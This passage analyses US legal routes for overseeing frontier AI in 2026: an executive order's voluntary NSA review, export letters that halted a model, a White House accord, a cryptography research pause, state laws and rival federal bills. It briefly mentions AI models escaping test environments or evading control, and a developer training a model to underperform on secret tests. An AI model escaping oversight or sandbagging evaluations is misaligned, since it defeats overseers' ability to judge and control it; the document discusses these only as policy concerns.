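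In law, a licensing system forbids an activity until an official permits it. No federal statute forbids the release of a frontier model, and the order could not have created such a ban by itself. It cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Just Security expects courts to quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme with no arguable statutory basis.

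The Center for American Progress calls the June export letter a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise. That criticism is fair politically but weaker legally. The order's disclaimer provides only that "nothing in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department therefore kept all its powers under ECRA, and the disclaimer gave developers no guarantee against licensing under those powers.

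#### What could happen to a developer that declines

The order contains no penalty for refusing, so any pressure has to come from other laws.

Officials could use section 705 of the DPA to demand test results, but its power to inspect "books" and premises probably would not let the NSA run an unreleased model for 30 days.

The Pentagon could also stop buying from the developer or exclude it as a supply chain risk. In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon and accepted uncertainty about how Claude would behave as a reason for exclusion, so refusing to let the government inspect a model might strengthen the case for excluding its developer. But exclusion would affect only government work, so a developer with few military customers could tolerate it.

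The remaining tool is the is-informed letter under ECRA, the only one of these tools that has taken a model off the market. Kessler almost certainly meant this letter when he told Congress that companies knew about BIS's tools. The legal basis for the June letter was weak, but a developer that received another would probably lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

Anthropic's case comes closest to testing whether the government punishes companies for declining review, since by one official's account the company launched Fable after the government had tried to delay it. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested at the time that the shutdown might preview how the order would work. But the case is imperfect evidence, because the letter followed Amazon's warning and there was not yet a framework for Anthropic to decline to join.

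#### Could a developer challenge the pressure itself?

Officials may ask a company for almost anything, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun-rights group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it. To identify a threat, courts consider whether the official has power over the company, how the request was worded, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Kessler's remark would help a developer on the last factor.

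The developer would still have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech, a question the Supreme Court has not decided. It would also have to sue the agency that was examining its next product. OpenAI agreed to the request and was able to launch broadly in less than two weeks, probably sooner than a court would have held a first hearing.

A large developer with foreign customers can therefore lawfully decline review, but doing so is risky. In the GPT-5.6 case, review worked in practice much like a licensing requirement. A real licensing system would have served OpenAI better in some ways, because licensing statutes usually give applicants published criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal.

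### The administration's reply

The administration presents the review as cooperation. In the order, it rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work closely with industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote in December that cooperation between the companies and the government was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

The developers' consent appears to be partly genuine. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department's testers early access to their models from 2024, long before anyone had used export law against a chatbot. Shortly before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cited this record to argue that the administration could reach its goals without coercive power. Just Security cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company even planned to push for mandatory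 evaluations of advanced systems, because no single laboratory should make such decisions alone.

Just Security gives a less flattering explanation for the industry's favourable reaction. Officials and the leading developers design the framework together, with no one else involved. A large company confident of its access to the White House may prefer case-by-case decisions to a general law because, unlike a smaller rival, it can borrow the government's authority and help decide which customers count as trusted. One law firm responded to the order by advising clients to engage "proactively" with the agencies so as to be well placed for selection.

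Cooperation has been quick. The departments had 60 days to write the framework, whereas BIS spent more than fourteen months on its DPA reporting rule and never finished it. Officials can also adapt the tests as models improve, without amending a regulation each time. The Congressional Research Service warns that important developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

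Stratfor warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. If the American lead is about three months, a twelve-day delay uses up a small part of it, but repeated or longer delays would use up much more.

### The September Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on social media, with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted voluntary standards that include independent audits and protection against models getting into systems they should not enter. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

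The Accord went beyond the June order's focus on hacking abilities to cover how the companies run themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. It adds that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

A task force under Clayton took charge of the follow-up. One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, had written the Pentagon's memorandum describing Anthropic as a security threat. In October the task force told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehaved and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

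The Accord contained no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

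The commitments are looser than the dates suggest. A company could comply by hiring an auditor on 31 December, because no deadline applies to the audit itself. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. There is no penalty for missing a date, although the Federal Trade Commission might claim that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised an audit and never arranged one. Outsiders can check in January whether the companies have named auditors and published their plans, but they have no comparable way to check the June framework.

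### The request to pause cryptography research

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring a very large number. Anyone who discovered a fast enough method could read private traffic or forge digital signatures. The government's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different problems.

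During 2026 at least three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. VandeHei reports that the developers had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

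VandeHei found it unclear whether everyone had agreed, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They said Google's research stopped in November and Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the post-quantum standards. They had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and begun adding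 safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The statement did not mention a pause. It defended the research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies may have stated their objection as plainly as they could while staying on good terms with the NSA.

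#### Which law would support a restriction

Reuters' sources say the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that go further. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users would find it harder to use AI models to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be compulsory, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

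Under the executive order on classification, the NSA may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A proof that Anthropic's researchers found on the company's own computers does not qualify unless a contract brings it under government control. Clearances are normally a condition of doing government work, and officials have rarely required them for theoretical science.

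Export law comes closer to covering the work. The control list includes technology for defeating encryption, and showing it to a foreign colleague would be a deemed export. Academic cryptographers are usually exempt because the EAR excludes fundamental research, but only if the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. By agreeing to withhold their methods, the companies may have given up the exclusion and brought the work under BIS's jurisdiction.

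The government has tried voluntary review before. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that cryptographers send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes but not block publication. In the 1990s the government tried instead to maintain strict mandatory controls on the use and export of strong encryption, but failed.

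#### Arguments over the pause

Altman said on a podcast that encryption was a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, and that deciding "who sees what when" was properly the government's job. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans are not allowed to do.

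One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is rough because a general lead in AI is not the same as a lead in cryptography. The other source said that some non-American cryptographers on staff could lose access to their own work if officials classified it.

A short pause while the government prepared its warning is fairly easy to defend, because attackers gain from early news of a weakness and defenders need time to change their systems. A lasting restriction is harder to defend, because it would also stop the laboratories from finding flaws they would have reported, and Soghoian's objection grows stronger as foreign models improve. Giving the NSA a first look would do less damage than a clearance requirement, since the research could continue.

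### What the law keeps secret

The DPA, ECRA and the CFIUS statute each protect information that companies give the government, but they differ in who can still obtain it. The executive order relies on none of them, so the voluntary review operates under contracts and general secrecy law.

| Route | What Congress can learn | What courts can learn | What rivals and the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
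| DPA, section 705(d) | No special right; committees rely on their general powers | No express exception; a judge may see the material if the government sues to enforce a demand | Nothing that a company has asked to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it harms national defence |
| ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) | Information obtained under the act, at the request of a relevant committee's chair or senior minority member | Little, because the act bars most ordinary review | Published rules and the Entity List, but not licence files unless the commerce secretary finds release to be in the national interest |
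| CFIUS, 50 U.S.C. 4565(c) | Case information, and briefings after a case closes, subject to confidentiality | Material relevant to a lawsuit; classified evidence in private | Presidential decisions, annual statistics, and what the parties agree to disclose |
| Order 14409 | No special right | Nothing unless somebody sues, and the order creates no enforceable rights | What companies announce and officials choose to share or leak |

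The ECRA clause is the most useful to a president's opponents. Gregory Meeks, as the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, can request, without the chair's consent, information that BIS has obtained under the act. The committee may not publish confidential material unless its full membership decides that secrecy is against the national interest, but its members can still find out what happened. The minority has no equivalent right if officials slow a model through the voluntary review instead, so a formal export order exposes the government to more scrutiny from Congress than an informal request does.

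Other laws shield the voluntary review from public disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified records and confidential business information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority. Because the NSA runs the tests, the government can also invoke a 1959 statute that exempts the agency from any legal requirement to disclose its activities.

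Agencies must publish rules of general application in the Federal Register, and an unpublished rule may not "adversely affect" anyone who had no actual notice of it. The leading developers probably have notice, since officials designed the framework with them. A start-up that never received a copy would have a stronger claim to this protection. But the government could reply that a voluntary framework binds nobody. If it wanted to stop the start-up's model, it would presumably cite the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) instead of the framework.

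#### What needs to be secret

Test results can guide attackers. If a report showed that a model had broken into a certain kind of power-station controller, hackers would know where to look. The tests also need to stay secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Companies will share more about an unreleased product if they trust officials to keep the information from competitors. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

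These reasons justify hiding the tests and the results, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding the definition of a covered model, the time limits or the number of models the government has held back. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified and adding a public screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review. The screen would be crude and need regular updates, but BIS has published exact thresholds for AI chips since 2022 while keeping licence applications confidential.

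Without published decisions, a developer has almost no basis for planning. A lawyer advising a start-up in December 2026 could point to the Fable letter, the twelve-day delay of GPT-5.6 and a press report that the administration had rejected unnamed models. The client could not learn from these what score is too high or how long a review might take. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out rules.

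Favouritism would also be hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. A company that suspected such treatment would need both models' classified test results to prove it, and it has no right to see even its own, which officials are to share only "as appropriate" under the order.

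## What security statutes cannot reach, and the laws proposed or passed instead

The NSA's tests of unreleased models focus on hacking ability, and the older statutes are almost as narrow. They generally let officials act only when there is a defence purpose, an export, a foreign investor or a government purchase, and AI can do serious harm without any of these.

### Four cases

Four hypothetical American companies have only American owners. One sells employers a model that ranks job applicants and marks down older women. Another runs a chatbot that encourages a 14-year-old to self-harm. A third offers a model that can plan attacks on hospital networks, but only to verified US citizens. The fourth company's managers tell nobody after a model escapes from its test environment.

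| Case | DPA (defence need) | ECRA (export) | CFIUS (foreign investor) | Supply chain laws (procurement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring model | No link to defence | A sale at home is not an export | No foreign investor | Bias is not sabotage |
| Harmful chatbot | No link to defence | Could limit foreign users, but not to protect an American child | No foreign investor | No government purchase |
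| Unsafe model sold only at home | Officials can ask questions but cannot ban it | No export | No foreign investor | Can keep it out of government work only |
| Hidden incident | Officials can demand answers if they know to ask | Matters only if controlled technology reached a foreigner | No foreign investor | Matters only if an agency uses the product and finds out |

Adding a foreign investor would change little. If a Chinese company owned the chatbot, the president could order a sale because of the data it held on American children. The new American owner could then run the chatbot unchanged.

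A company could ignore an order like the one that took Fable offline if it sold only to verified citizens, which is unusual, and kept foreign staff away from its model.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the most useful power for learning about incidents that AI developers have not disclosed. The Commerce Department can now use it to survey developers, but no standing duty to report has existed since President Trump revoked President Biden's order.

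Other laws already deal with the first two cases. Federal civil rights law covers discriminatory hiring whether a person or a program ranks the applicants, and since January 2026 Illinois has expressly barred employers from using AI that discriminates. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. The main new laws on unsafe frontier models and hidden incidents also come from the states.

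### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they test for and manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

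New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

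These laws require little that the leading developers were not already doing. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wrote that the bill would formalise practices it and many competitors already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' stricter proposals failed, while modest ones modelled on industry practice became law. A company can therefore comply by following a weak framework, though breaking a published safety promise can now cost it money.

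Under the DPA, a company can ask the government to keep its answers secret. The state laws instead require the company to publish its framework and model reports on its website, where outside scientists and customers can compare them with competitors'. But California keeps individual incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries. The fourth company would have to report its escaped model to the state without being asked, but the public might never learn which company it was.

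Unlike the federal government, states have no routine access to classified intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights, and they cannot license exports. California's SB 53 does not let the state block a model's release. State laws apply to companies through their business in the state, so they cover any developer with a national market but might miss a laboratory elsewhere that uses its model only internally.

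State AI laws may also not last. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes three White House tactics against them: seeking a federal law to override them, directing agencies by executive order to challenge them, and pressuring Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill began in June 2026 as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have restricted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because of this restriction, then endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the restriction. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the revised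 bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

The bill creates an under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department, who must use notice and comment to write the rules. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer:

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
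| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, over three years | Continuous assessment by a government-licensed evaluator |

The sponsors argue that this spares start-ups, but under the revenue test a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit required. The under secretary could raise the thresholds as technology changes but could not lower them, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would remain outside the bill.

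Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after they had good reason to believe it had happened. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

#### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", using nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California. The risk would have to involve the model providing weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

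If the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had been law in June 2026, Howard Lutnick could still have taken Fable offline that Friday evening, provided he made a preliminary determination that it met this test. But he would have had to give his reasons and state what would end the order. He would also have had to offer Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why there was no time. Four congressional committees would have received the order within three days.

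Anthropic could have asked for a hearing immediately, and Lutnick would have had to prove his case and decide within 30 days. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the secretary must make a full written finding and publish a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

No judge would have reviewed the eighteen-day shutdown under this bill either. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. Once an order was final, courts could strike it down as arbitrary, which ECRA does not let them do with export controls.

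Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same tasks might have helped less than the company hoped. The bill excludes information publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model", so officials could disregard what a rival chatbot can produce. Anthropic could reply that the definition also requires weapons help "that is not publicly available", and that anyone can get help from a public chatbot.

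The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another Fable letter on those grounds. Officials could try to avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger, such as use by foreign military intelligence, though a court could examine their actual reason.

The July version overrides state requirements on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in their summary. Under this version, states can still protect children and regulate employers that use AI.

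### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that the government should have legal power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). In October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

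The draft sets a threshold for harm similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

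The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this makes a dangerous model very hard to stop. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override the state frontier laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

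Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, points out that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but does not mention the harm of leaving it available. A judge would presumably consider that danger when deciding whether the risk was imminent, but a bill about catastrophes should say so explicitly.

Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. It also has a reasonable argument for involving a judge, because two departments had restricted its products that year and a court found that one of them had done so illegally. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day when the evidence is clear. These points do not address the criticism of self-certified evaluators, whose customers would have a strong incentive to choose the least demanding one. Hashim, who is otherwise critical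 of the draft, considers its provisions on company security and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and would change.

### A 72-hour emergency review

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes something between these two bills. Rasser would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, an independent agency that reviews frontier models for 30 days before release. If a threat were credible and acute, the agency could conduct a 72-hour review and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency confirmed the threat and explained its decision in writing within 30 days. Courts could review the order.

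Rasser would match the remedy to the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a model that gave moderate help to attackers might be limited to fewer customers. Under this approach, officials could have ordered Anthropic to fix Fable in June without cutting off every user.

Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would only be checking a particular claim against results from its earlier review. This argument works for a reported jailbreak, but less well for a model the agency has never seen or a danger it has never tested for.

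| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Self-certified, registered with the department | The agency, helped by accredited outsiders |
| Who blocks a model | Commerce secretary | Federal judge | The agency |
| When a court decides | After a final order | Before any order | After an order |
| State frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden | Not addressed |

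### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of them. The Senate was working on its own draft, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled by the end of September. According to Newsquawk, which relays anonymous sources, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models.

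Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though the two are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two rival proposals that appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government testers inside AI companies and could limit how fast those companies let AI improve itself. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from the summer. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

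### What the First Amendment would allow

A new statute could settle whether officials have power over a model, but the First Amendment would still limit how they used that power. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone can hear it.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption. The government had told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal trial court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. Three years later an appeals panel agreed, and faulted the licensing scheme for lacking clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review. The panel did not decide whether object code, the version that runs on a computer, is also speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so *Bernstein* is not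 binding precedent.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. The distinction makes sense because researchers read algorithms to understand ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of weights. But banning a chatbot would also cut off the text people create with it, which Mark and Scher think is probably protected.

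If releasing a model counts as speech, the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, become important. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft fits these requirements best because a judge rules before any halt takes effect. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable because a provisional order could halt a model for 45 days without a judge's ruling. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would need published criteria and short deadlines to be safe from a First Amendment challenge.

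The government could argue that it is regulating what a program does, not the ideas it expresses. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it upheld an order against posting software that broke the copy protection on DVDs. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for models to survive on the whole, and worry more that agencies would write its rules too slowly.

They think a law classifying AI research would be much harder to justify, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This requirement also bears on the NSA's proposed limits on cryptography. A weakness in the encryption banks use today might meet that test, but a general advance in mathematics probably would not.

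Developers could also challenge publication duties as compelled speech. The state laws are more vulnerable to this challenge than Biden's requirement for confidential reports was. But a company's description of its own safety tests is mostly factual, which makes the duty to publish it easier to defend.

### The case for keeping the security route

The Commerce Department stopped Fable in about a day, but the bills would take much longer to work even if Congress passed one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The largest would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the government licensed the first one. If the bill became law in January 2027 and licensing began that July, the first compulsory assessments would start in mid-2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not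 apply for 18 months.

Some of the danger is also military. Foreign intelligence services want to steal model weights, and a model that can hack a hospital can also hack an air base. The NSA may know from intercepted messages which group is attempting such a theft or attack, but it cannot put that intelligence in a public rule, and a state attorney general would never see it. Export controls would still be needed to stop a developer from sending its weights to a hostile government, which none of the state laws can do.

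Existing offices also have experience. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five leading developers, while a new regulator would first have to hire staff. But according to Rasser, CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, while its British counterpart has spent about ten times as much. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. Capacity is therefore a weaker argument for using existing offices than access to secret intelligence, which money alone could not replace.

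Congress has been slow to regulate AI, and the president is partly responsible. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation while lawmakers struggled to agree. LawAI, a research group that reviewed existing powers over AI in 2024, considers a federal statute urgent whether or not the Fable order was wise.

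Congress could also keep the intelligence agencies involved without letting them make the rules. Rasser's agency would borrow NSA staff and have its own secure computers for classified tests, but it would have to publish unclassified findings and defend its orders in court.
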